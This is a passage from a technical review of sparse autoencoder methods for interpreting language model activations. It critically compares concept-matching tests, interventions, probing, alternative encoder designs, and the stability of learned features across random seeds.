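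Liu and colleagues measure how much the features change when a single concept does. For each word pair, they take the 32 features whose values differ most, convert the values to percentile ranks, and count how many ranks change by more than each of several thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. They interpret small changes as a sign that features respond to one concept at a time. ConCA with layer normalization had the smallest changes, and top-k and batch-top-k had the largest. The comparison is hard to interpret because a sparse feature's rank tends to change a lot when the feature switches on, while a ConCA feature is never really off. The measure also doesn't show whether the features that changed are related to the concept. Repeating it separately for SAEs with the same number of active features would at least make the sparse schemes comparable.

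## Other tests: grammatical interventions, probing and training on labelled pairs

In Liu and colleagues' comparisons on the 27 concepts, ConCA had higher match scores than the SAE schemes, and p-annealing did better than top-k, with an average of 0.656 against 0.585 on Pythia-70m. All of those scores come from one procedure, which correlates features with probes on isolated words. Other researchers have tested SAEs on linguistic concepts by changing features and observing the model's output, by training classifiers on feature values, or by using pairs or labels in training. Their results give fairly good support to the claim that single features can track linguistic concepts, but little to the ranking of schemes, mainly because almost none of these studies compare the same schemes.

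### Interventions on grammatical features

A high correlation means that a feature is active at the right times, but the model might still make no use of the feature's decoder direction. To test this, researchers change the feature's value from $z_j$ to some other value $v$ while the model is running. If they leave alone the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the new activation is

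$$x' = x + (v - z_j)\,d_j .$$

Setting $v$ to zero ablates the feature, which changes nothing on tokens where the feature was already inactive. Setting $v$ to a large value amplifies the feature, adding the decoder direction even on tokens where the encoder would never activate it. Amplification therefore tests the decoder, unlike the match score, which tests the encoder.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of intervention to test whether a model has one representation of a concept such as the plural for all languages or a separate one for each. They trained gated SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which learned mostly from English text, and of Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. They also trained a probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept, using sentences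 with grammatical annotations.

They then looked for the features that influence each probe most. Ablating each feature would take a separate run, so they estimated the effects from gradients. For example, if a probe's output rises by 0.5 for each unit of a feature, changing the feature from 4 to 0 should lower the output by about 2. In practice, they averaged the gradient over several points between the two values, which is slower but more accurate. They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe. For the same concept, the sets for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

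Ablating the shared features shows how much the probes depend on them. In Llama-3-8B, ablating every feature that appeared in the top sets of at least two languages lowered the probes' average performance to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. Brinkmann and colleagues describe this as near chance, which slightly overstates the drop if chance is 50%, as it would be for a balanced choice between two values.

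Some drop was almost guaranteed, because the features were selected for their influence on the same probes. The comparison between the two ablations is more informative, since a quarter of the features accounts for nearly the whole drop. But the experiment removes many features at once, so it doesn't show that any single one carries a concept. Concepts also share some features. Two grammatical values, such as "plural" and "past", shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average. "Singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6%, which is understandable because a word like the French "il" expresses both.

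In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues tested single features more directly. They picked one feature each for tense, number and gender by inspecting the texts that activate it. They had the model translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one of these features to a multiple of its highest observed value. They left out gender for Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. An intervention counted as successful if a probe labelled the new translation differently from the normal one, for example as past instead of present. Across 64 examples per setting, changing one feature was often enough to change the label, but for some concepts it often wasn't.

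They also counted how often the outputs of the probes for all other concepts stayed the same, and found that side effects were generally rare. This number is only meaningful together with the success rate, because an intervention that does nothing also has no side effects.

The interventions often required setting feature values far above any that occur naturally, which sometimes made the model repeat a word endlessly, and the right value differed between concepts and languages. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features strongly affected a probe but had no similar effect on what the model wrote. They suggest that the model may use separate processes to represent a concept and to produce it. If so, a feature's high match score for past tense would be weak evidence that it can make a model write in the past tense.

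Other features do distinguish languages. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used such features to improve control over which language a model writes in. Liu and colleagues' four translation concepts test for features of this kind.

### Six linguistic levels, from sounds to politeness

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of language in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*. They chose 18 phenomena from a linguistics textbook, spanning phonetics, phonology, morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics, and wrote about 160 sentences for each. The numbers below are from the February 2025 version; a revised version, *LinguaLens*, appeared at the EMNLP conference that November.

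Their test sentences come with two kinds of contrast. For "I like these books", the minimal pair is "I like these book", which drops only the plural ending and is ungrammatical. The counterfactual sentence is "I like this book", which also changes "these" to "this" and so stays grammatical. Using both is sensible because a feature that only detects grammatical errors could pass the first contrast but would fail the second.

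Jing and colleagues searched for features that match linguistic phenomena in a published set of SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each candidate by how often it becomes active when the phenomenon is added and how often it stops being active when the phenomenon is removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best feature for past tense scored 100, the best for plural nouns 99.4, and the best for the "-er" suffix in words like "teacher" 96.9. Metaphor had the lowest score, 81.6, and all the others were above 92.

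Features are less likely to match by chance here than in the 27-concept test. Each layer has about 260,000 features, which gives over 8 million candidates, but a random feature would still be very unlikely to sort so many sentences perfectly. A bigger concern is that a feature could succeed through a shortcut. For example, a feature for the word "like" would separate "Her eyes shine like stars" from "Her eyes shine" without any information about similes. The labels for sounds are also hard to interpret. Nearly every English sentence contains a vowel, so the sentences with and without the "vowel" phenomenon must differ in some narrower way.

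The interventions were much less successful. Jing and colleagues selected five features, set each to 10 or to 0 while the model wrote, and asked GPT-4o whether the phenomenon was more or less prominent than in the normal output. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen features from the same layer. The table shows the percentage of 50 trials in which the phenomenon changed in the intended direction.

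| Phenomenon | Amplified: chosen feature | Amplified: random features | Ablated: chosen feature | Ablated: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

The table doesn't support Jing and colleagues' conclusion that all five features have a clear causal effect. With 50 trials per condition, differences of up to about 20 percentage points can easily arise by chance. The effect for politeness exceeds this in both directions, the effect for the linking verb does so when the feature is amplified, and simile is borderline. For past tense, the counts are 6 trials against 2 and 24 against 22. Past tense is also the only one of the five that resembles a concept on the 27-concept list, and its feature was a perfect detector.

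Jing and colleagues suggest that other features may compensate when one is missing. That could explain why the ablations had weak effects, but not why amplifying the past tense feature did so little. For simile and politeness, they also changed up to four related features in one layer at once, with 200 trials each. This had hardly any more effect than changing one feature, once they accounted for the effect of changing the same number of random features.

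Neither study compares training schemes. Brinkmann and colleagues used only gated SAEs, which are missing from both of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, and Jing and colleagues used only the published set. Testing the ranking would require repeating such interventions with SAEs that differ only in their training scheme.

### Probing with few examples and on shifted data

Liu and colleagues compared ConCA with top-k, batch-top-k and p-annealing on a second task. They took 113 datasets in which each text has one of two labels, and trained linear classifiers on the feature values using only 4 to 128 labelled examples. The idea is that if features match concepts, only one or a few of them will be relevant to the labels, so a classifier should learn from very few examples.

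Liu and colleagues measured the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. ConCA often scored higher, especially with layer or group normalization, but they report that the differences are not statistically significant. With 113 datasets, a large and consistent advantage would probably have shown up, so ConCA's higher match scores seem to bring at most a small benefit here.

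They also used eight datasets whose test texts differ from the training texts. Some replace names with fictional characters, insert random letters, reverse the order of names or translate the text. ConCA did better than the SAEs on nearly all of them. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least seven of eight independent comparisons only about 4% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that ConCA's features are more robust.

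ConCA's advantage with linear classifiers is weaker evidence that its features match concepts. Apart from the normalization step, a ConCA feature is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and so is any weighted sum of ConCA features. A linear classifier on ConCA's output is therefore almost the same as a linear classifier on the activation itself. It could do well even if no single feature matched a concept, as long as the encoder loses little information. SAEs set most of their feature values to zero and may lose useful information by doing so. Training a classifier directly on the activations would show how much of ConCA's advantage comes from that loss. Restricting each classifier to one feature would also test more directly whether individual features match concepts.

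### Changing how the encoder scores features

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, ran single-feature tests of this sort. They studied how the SAE's encoder scores features, which most comparisons hold fixed. Whatever the training scheme, the encoder normally scores a feature by the inner product of its weights $w_i$ and the activation $x$, which equals the cosine of the angle between them times both of their lengths. A long activation that is poorly aligned with a feature can therefore score higher than a short one that is well aligned.

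They replace the inner product with

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_i ,$$

where $x$ is the activation after subtracting the decoder's offset, and $a$ determines how much its length matters. At $a = 1$ the score is the usual inner product, up to a constant factor, and at $a = 0$ it is a pure cosine. Suppose one token's activation has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with the feature, and another has length 2 and a cosine of 0.9. At $a = 1$ their scores are 3 and 1.8, leaving the constants aside. At $a = 0.26$ they are about 0.55 and 1.08, so the order reverses.

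The value 0.26 was learned in training, which starts at $a = 0$ and can move towards the inner product if length is useful. In another version, where each feature has its own exponent, the exponents averaged about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

The reason for the change is that many recent models rescale activations to a standard length before each processing step, so the length of a token's activation has little effect on what happens next. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens, the model's predictions shifted 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

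The batch-top-k SAEs were trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with 65,536 features each, and they differ only in the encoder score. Each SAE was tested on eight labelled datasets. For each dataset, the measure is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the feature that best predicts the label. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Encoder score | Explained variance | Single-feature accuracy |
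|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.770 | 0.667 |
| Cosine, one exponent for all features | 0.769 | 0.808 |
| Cosine, an exponent for each feature | 0.771 | 0.813 |

This is a large gain at equal reconstruction. The biggest improvements were in detecting natural languages and programming languages, but accuracy still rose by 9.1 percentage points without those two. The usual automatic check, based on a language model's descriptions of the features, showed no real difference, with 19% to 21% of features rated interpretable in each of the three SAEs.

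Most of the gain comes from features that the standard SAE doesn't have. Naihin and Stambler found 8,661 standard features with a counterpart in the cosine SAE, that is, a feature active on the same tokens and with a similar decoder direction. When they allowed only these shared features, the gap in one of the three runs shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. The standard SAE's other 55,789 features were active mainly on tokens with long activations, and the quarter of tokens with the longest accounted for 86% of the times they were active. Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that these features may still carry information that the eight datasets don't cover.

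Batch-top-k is particularly prone to this problem because tokens compete for a shared number of active features, and those with long activations take up many of them. In ordinary top-k, features compete only within a token, where the activation's length multiplies all their inner products equally. Cosine scoring improved top-k SAEs too, but by only 5 to 7 points. Naihin and Stambler haven't tested it with gated or JumpReLU SAEs, or with other schemes that use a penalty, such as p-annealing.

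The advantage of cosine scoring also depends on the task, the model and the layer. For sentiment, the inner product was 3.5 points better, perhaps because a vector's length carries some information about sentiment. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, cosine scoring gained only 3.4 points. On three older models, including Pythia-2.8B, it lost its advantage at deep layers. These models use layer normalization, and Naihin and Stambler suspect that subtracting the mean lets some information about length pass through the normalization.

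That exception matters for the 27-concept test, which uses the last layer of Pythia models, so cosine scoring may not improve its match scores.

It also matters for explaining ConCA's results. If an activation doubles in length, the encoder's outputs before normalization roughly double, and layer normalization then divides out the factor of two. ConCA with layer normalization therefore ignores most of the activation's length, much as cosine scoring does. Some of its advantage over SAEs could come from this rather than from the theory of log-probabilities, although the poor results of cosine scoring at deep Pythia layers count against the idea. Training a p-annealed SAE on activations of equal length and comparing its match scores with ConCA's would test this with little compute.

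### Learning from differences between texts

An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct everything in an activation, including many things that are irrelevant to the concept of interest. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on differences instead. They take two texts with the activations $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ and feed $\delta = \tilde{x} - x$ into an autoencoder without a ReLU:

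$$\hat{c} = W_{\text{enc}}(\delta - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \hat{\delta} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat{c} + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training minimizes the average of $\|\delta - \hat{\delta}\|_2^2$ while keeping the average of $\|\hat{c}\|_1$ below a fixed limit, and it needs no labels for which concepts changed. If concepts are linear, the subtraction cancels everything the two texts have in common and leaves only the concepts that changed. The texts "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three of about five concepts, so $\hat{c}$ should need only three nonzero entries.

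Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers the direction of each changing concept, but not its order in the list or its scale. The conditions require, among other things, that there are no more changing concepts than entries in the activation and that no two concepts always change together. The proof limits the number of active entries, but in practice they use the L1 limit instead.

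The example of French legal texts, where an ordinary SAE may merge the two concepts, also shows why sparsity works better on differences. Suppose the concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and only one of the two concepts changes between the texts in each pair. With one feature for each concept, a change of size 1 needs one feature with the value 1. With one feature for their sum and one for their difference, also of length 1, the same change needs two features with values of about 0.71 each. This raises the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41, so sparsity favours the separate concepts.

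The main comparison uses the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. The score is the average correlation between each concept's labels and its matched feature. It is called the MCC, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use that name for an average of cosines. GemmaScope is a published set of SAEs trained on a large amount of general text, while the probe uses the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift | GemmaScope | Top-k | ReLU | JumpReLU | Probe |
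|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Masculine to feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, both can change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

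The results with correlated concepts are the most impressive, and they agree with the theory. The modest lead on English to French and on masculine to feminine is less informative. Each pair in those two datasets differs in only one concept, so nearly every difference vector already points roughly in the concept direction, and averaging them would give a good estimate. An ordinary SAE would have to separate that direction from everything else that distinguishes one word from another.

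On more natural data, the lead is uneven. For refusal, it is only 0.01 over GemmaScope and the ReLU SAE, and all the unlabelled methods are far behind the probe. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that their method is generally better than SAEs. They also note that one can pair any two texts from a dataset. This would remove the need for careful pairing, but random texts differ in many concepts at once, so the differences would be less sparse.

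The table also includes a small comparison of ordinary training schemes, without p-annealing. Top-k leads ReLU by 0.01 to 0.02 on the first three datasets, which is less than one standard deviation across runs, and ReLU leads on refusal. These results neither confirm nor contradict the order of the SAE schemes on the 27 concepts.

The directions were also useful for changing activations. Joshi and colleagues learned an English-to-French direction from words about occupations and added it to activations for household objects. The results were closer to the activations for the French words than those obtained with directions from ordinary SAEs, which did no better than simple baselines. For gender, they used biographies to choose a decoder direction that matched the gender labels. Adding it made Gemma produce mostly female pronouns at a lower strength than the corresponding GemmaScope direction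 needed. A direction from paired data can therefore both match the labels and affect the output, which Jing and colleagues' past tense feature mostly failed to do.

### Adding labels after ordinary training

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tells the SAE which feature should represent which concept. The first stage of training is that of an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty. In the second stage, Yang and colleagues reserve one feature for each concept on a fixed list and add three terms to the objective:

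- an alignment loss, which rewards the reserved feature for being the most active one when its concept is present
- a decorrelation loss, which penalizes correlations between the reserved features and the free ones
- a value loss, which trains a small additional network to predict the correct answer from the reserved features alone.

Yang and colleagues used facts about people, rather than grammar, as their concepts. They invented 1,000 biographies, fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer questions about them, and reserved features for six relations: birth city, birth date, employer, university, major and city of work. They left another 10,000 features unassigned. At layer 6, the correct reserved feature was the most active one for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of those with unfamiliar wording, compared with 17% expected by chance.

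The reserved features also control the model's answers. When Yang and colleagues added the "university" direction while the model was answering a question about a birth date, it named Wesleyan University instead of a date. The reported success rate for such swaps is 94.8% in the abstract but 84.7% in the detailed results for layer 6.

By their measures, an ordinary SAE did far worse, spreading each relation over hundreds or thousands of features while AlignSAE used about one. This probably exaggerates the difference. They average each feature's activation over questions about one relation, then calculate from the distribution of these averages how many features are effectively in use. Suppose 99 features are equally active on every question about a person, and one more is just as active, but only on questions about birth dates. The effective number for birth dates would be 100, even though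 one feature matches them perfectly.

Another measure, the mutual information gap, has a similar weakness. It compares the two features that carry the most information about a concept, and the ordinary SAE scored zero. A zero can mean either that no feature is informative or that two features are equally informative. One might object that the match score would give full credit in both of my hypothetical cases, and it would be worth computing for this SAE.

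A more direct comparison used two-step questions built from 20 relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" Swaps with AlignSAE succeeded about four times as often as swaps with an ordinary SAE. They also succeeded more often than swaps with a probe's weights, although the probe recognized the relations almost perfectly. One would expect this if the vector that detects a concept differs from the one that produces it.

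None of this shows that an SAE trained without labels would have found the same relations. Each reserved feature is a weighted sum of the activation's entries followed by a ReLU, and the alignment loss is the usual loss for training a classifier. The reserved features are in effect a probe inside the SAE, so their accuracy shows no more than an ordinary probe's would. An SAE trained without labels would learn the same direction only if it made the reconstruction better or sparser, and a probe can easily detect some concepts whose directions do neither.

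Yang and colleagues' ablations support the same conclusion. Without the alignment loss, the reserved features identified the relation no better than chance. Skipping the first, unlabelled stage made reconstruction and sparsity much worse, but the features were still right on 97% of held-out questions, compared with 95% for the full procedure. The match between features and concepts therefore came almost entirely from the labels. Yang and colleagues say that the one-to-one mapping is a product of the supervision and doesn't necessarily reflect how the model organizes its concepts.

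Sparse shift autoencoders are an intermediate case, since they receive no labels but benefit from the choice of pairs. If the pairs differ only in verb endings, the method will probably find verb endings. Training these autoencoders on random sentence pairs and then computing match scores for the 27 concepts would allow a fairer comparison with ordinary SAEs.

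## Stability across random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights set by the seed. Liu and colleagues trained each SAE in their comparison three times, which gives a rough idea of how much the match scores depend on the seed. A concept can get the same score in every run from different features, because the matching procedure searches all 32,768 features again each time. The past tense, for example, could score 0.7 three times with three unrelated features. Repeatable scores are enough for ranking training schemes, but claiming that a model has a feature for the past tense, or using that feature in another experiment, also requires the same feature to appear in each run.

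### How much the match scores vary

Each published score comes with a deviation, presumably the standard deviation over the three runs. In the table, the single-concept columns show the average of these deviations over the 27 concepts. The mean-score columns show the deviation of the score averaged over all concepts, which Liu and colleagues report for the two larger models.

| Scheme | Single concept, 70m | Single concept, 1.4b | Single concept, 2.8b | Mean score, 1.4b | Mean score, 2.8b |
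|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Batch-top-k | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| P-annealing | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Structured SAE | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

For top-k and batch-top-k, the mean score varies much less across seeds than the score of a single concept. This is expected if the seed affects each concept independently, because most of the variation then cancels out in an average over 27 concepts. Under that assumption, top-k's deviations for single concepts on Pythia-2.8b imply a deviation of about 0.009 for the mean, close to the reported 0.008. The mean scores are steady enough to show that p-annealing beats top-k on this model, where the gap is 0.055, but not that the structured SAE beats p-annealing, where the gap is 0.009.

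Scores for single concepts are much less certain. The most extreme case is batch-top-k's score of 0.559 ± 0.117 on Pythia-2.8b for the change from the "-ing" form to the third person singular. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.27 to 0.85. The other three schemes scored between 0.68 and 0.73 on this concept, so batch-top-k could be the worst of the four or the best. For a typical concept on this model, a gap of less than about 0.09 between top-k and p-annealing could easily be due to chance.

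Three runs give an even poorer estimate of the spread. The true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one. Averaging over 27 concepts improves the estimate, and p-annealing has a smaller average deviation than top-k on all three models, so it may well be the more stable scheme.

Some of the published deviations can't be ordinary standard deviations across seeds. On Pythia-1.4b, p-annealing's mean score has a deviation of 0.019, while its scores on single concepts have an average deviation of 0.012. The deviation of the mean can't exceed the average deviation of the concepts if both figures come from the same runs. On Pythia-2.8b, the structured SAE's score for pronoun to possessive is 0.995 ± 0.021. A correlation can't exceed 1, so three correlations that average 0.995 have a standard deviation of at most 0.01. These may be errors in two entries, or the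 deviations for these two schemes may have been calculated differently. Either way, the individual scores are needed to confirm that p-annealing and the structured SAE are as stable as they appear.

The deviations also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of words, since all three runs use the same lists. For a correlation of 0.6 over 100 words, the textbook standard error is about 0.06, which is larger than the typical spread between runs. A scheme could therefore get nearly the same score in every run and still score noticeably differently on another 50 verbs.

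### Matching the features of two SAEs

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary. Swapping two features, along with their encoder weights and decoder directions, leaves the SAE's reconstructions unchanged. Feature 500 in one run therefore has no special connection to feature 500 in another, so researchers have to work out which features correspond.

The usual method compares two SAEs as the cosine-based MCC does for artificial data, but with the second SAE's decoder directions in place of the true directions. The Hungarian algorithm again pairs the two SAEs' features one to one. A simpler method matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several features share a neighbour. In practice the two methods mostly agree.

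Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair features across seeds twice, once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights. They call a feature shared if both pairings give it the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. Random directions almost never have a cosine that high, so hardly any features can pass by chance. The threshold is still fairly loose, because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

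Two top-k SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia-160m, with 32,768 features each, shared only 42% of their features. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Measured by cosine similarity, most features had either a close counterpart in the other SAE or nothing similar. With 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was about 30%.

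When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160m, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features are easy to interpret, so a sensible description doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another SAE. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 0.87 accuracy where the feature was active.

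Several settings affect the overlap:

- Larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features.
- Top-k SAEs with a higher $k$ share fewer features.
- Longer training increases the overlap.
- The overlap is lower in the first layers and the last layer than in the middle ones.
- SAEs trained with an L1 penalty share more features than top-k SAEs, even when equally many features are active.

The 27-concept test uses activations from the last layer, where overlap is lower, so its results may depend more on the seed. The result for the L1 penalty may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared, since those studies used L1 penalties. Their SAEs were also smaller.

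### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate how often each individual feature returns. They trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on a middle layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr\}.$$

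The average of $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. About half were stable, meaning that they returned in at least 95% of the SAEs, and a tenth were unstable, returning in at most 5%. These results aren't comparable with the lower figure of 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues ignore the encoder weights, and their SAEs are half the size and use a different model.

They also compared training schemes on the same layer:

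| Scheme | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Batch-top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

This confirms that the L1 penalty gives more stable features than top-k at similar sparsity. L1 SAEs also reconstruct worse, but their stability can't come only from leaving out the difficult parts of an activation, because the L1 SAE with 91 active features reconstructs about as well as the top-k SAE with 32 and still has far more stable features.

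Top-k and batch-top-k are practically identical in stability, so it matters little whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole batch. Neither study includes p-annealing. Starting with an L1 penalty should make it more stable, but the lower exponents it uses later can trap different runs in different local optima. The smaller deviations in its match scores suggest that it keeps some of the L1 penalty's stability, but this evidence is weak because those deviations are in doubt.

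Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable or unstable features from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features, which more than made up for the difference. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

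Unstable features also tend to depend more on spelling, such as words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran". In automatically written descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones. Examples of stable features include one for reflexive pronouns and one for adjectives starting with "un-". This is mildly encouraging for the 27 concepts, most of which are common and grammatical. But verb endings are also spelling patterns, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't check whether features for them are stable.

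As the number of training tokens rose from 10 million to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at around 8%.

A control experiment used SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still get high scores. Measuring stability therefore detects a failure that those scores miss.

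### The same plane with different axes

A feature found by one SAE can be missing from an SAE trained with another seed, even though both capture the same information. Suppose two entries of the activation describe a verb. The first is 1 for "-s" forms and −1 for plain forms, and the second is 1 for "accept" and −1 for "add". Two SAEs each have four features in the plane of these entries, with decoder directions of length 1. The directions in SAE A point right, up, left and down, and those in SAE B are the same four rotated by 45 degrees.

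| Word | Activation | Active in SAE A | Active in SAE B |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | (1, 1) | right 1, up 1 | up-right 1.41 |
| adds | (1, −1) | right 1, down 1 | down-right 1.41 |
| accept | (−1, 1) | left 1, up 1 | up-left 1.41 |
| add | (−1, −1) | left 1, down 1 | down-left 1.41 |

Both SAEs perfectly reconstruct every point in the plane, including the four words. On these four words alone, a sparsity penalty would be lower for SAE B, which needs one feature per word instead of two. But if the activations in the training text point in all directions of the plane equally often, both SAEs have the same average penalty, and which one training produces depends on the starting weights.

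SAE A's "right" feature is active on both "-s" forms and on neither plain form, so its correlation with a probe for the ending is 1. In SAE B, the "up-right" and "down-right" features are each active on only one of the "-s" forms, so each has a correlation of only 0.58. By a test that looks for a single feature, SAE A would appear to have the concept and SAE B would appear to mostly lack it.

Comparing decoder directions would hardly reveal the difference. Each feature in SAE B has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest neighbours in SAE A, just above the usual threshold, so all four would count as reproduced. In other arrangements, none would. For example, non-negative combinations of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart reach every point in the plane, and a second such set can be rotated 60 degrees from the first. The best cosine between the two sets is then 0.5, even though both cover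 the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data. They created 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and trained top-k SAEs on sums of eight directions. The SAEs recovered the other 80 directions in nearly every run. Features for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the individual true directions poorly.

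The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The decoder directions of the unstable features cover much the same part of the space in different runs, which fits the explanation. But that part is large, with an effective dimension of about 450–500 out of 768 (59–65%), compared with 80–81% for the stable features. Some of this difference might arise because there are fewer unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that rotation within a shared subspace needn't explain every unstable feature.

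A low match score in one run is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has missed a concept. Rotating features could produce a large spread between runs, like batch-top-k's ± 0.117, but so could other causes. Also scoring the best weighted sum of two or three features would help show whether rotation is the cause. If this combined score is high and steady across runs while the single-feature score varies, the concept is probably in the SAE but not aligned with one feature.

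### Penalizing large weights

The simplest remedy comes from Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They add the squares of all encoder and decoder weights to the training objective:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_2^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2\right).$$

Their SAEs keep every decoder direction at length 1, so the decoder's part of the penalty is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. The idea is that sparsity alone leaves many equally good solutions, and favoring small weights should narrow the choice.

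They trained top-k SAEs with three seeds on a middle layer of Pythia-70m, the smallest model in the 27-concept comparison. By Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the seeds shared fewer than 2% of live features without the penalty and about 35% with it. The figure without the penalty is much lower than the 42% on Pythia-160m. Shorter training might account for part of the gap.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the penalty kills about 90% of the features. At $k = 40$, the SAE had 16,384 live features without the penalty and 1,699 with it. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Smaller SAEs also overlap more across seeds, so an SAE trained with 1,700 features and no penalty might be just as stable. Jedryszek and Crook suspect this is largely true, but haven't tested it.

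They also added decoder directions to the model's activations as it generated text, and had a language model judge whether the text moved towards the feature's described meaning. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalized one. However, they left out features without a valid description, which excluded none of the 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE but 115 of the 300 from the penalized one. If those 115 count as failures, the penalized SAE's success rate is 8.0%, not much higher than the ordinary SAE's.

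### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, blame much of the instability on the freedom of the encoder. In an ordinary SAE, a feature's encoder weights $w_i$ can point in a completely different direction from its decoder direction $d_i$. They require that

$$w_i \cdot d_i = 1$$

for every feature. If an activation consists only of $d_i$ multiplied by some strength, the encoder then recovers exactly that strength, leaving the offsets aside. To enforce the rule, they train an unrestricted vector $a_i$ and add as much of the decoder direction as necessary:

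$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i\cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i .$$

For example, if $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $a_i = (0.4, 0.3)$, the encoder weights become $(1, 0.3)$. The encoder can still use the second entry to cancel interference from other features. The method adds no penalty and no setting to tune.

To measure stability, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of top-k SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. They plotted the average similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other SAE during training. The aligned SAEs were more similar to each other than the standard ones throughout, and the gap opened early. Some of this gap may arise because aligned training leaves almost no dead features. A dead feature gets little or no training signal, so it tends to stay near its random starting direction, which lowers the average similarity. Measuring only live features would remove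 this effect.

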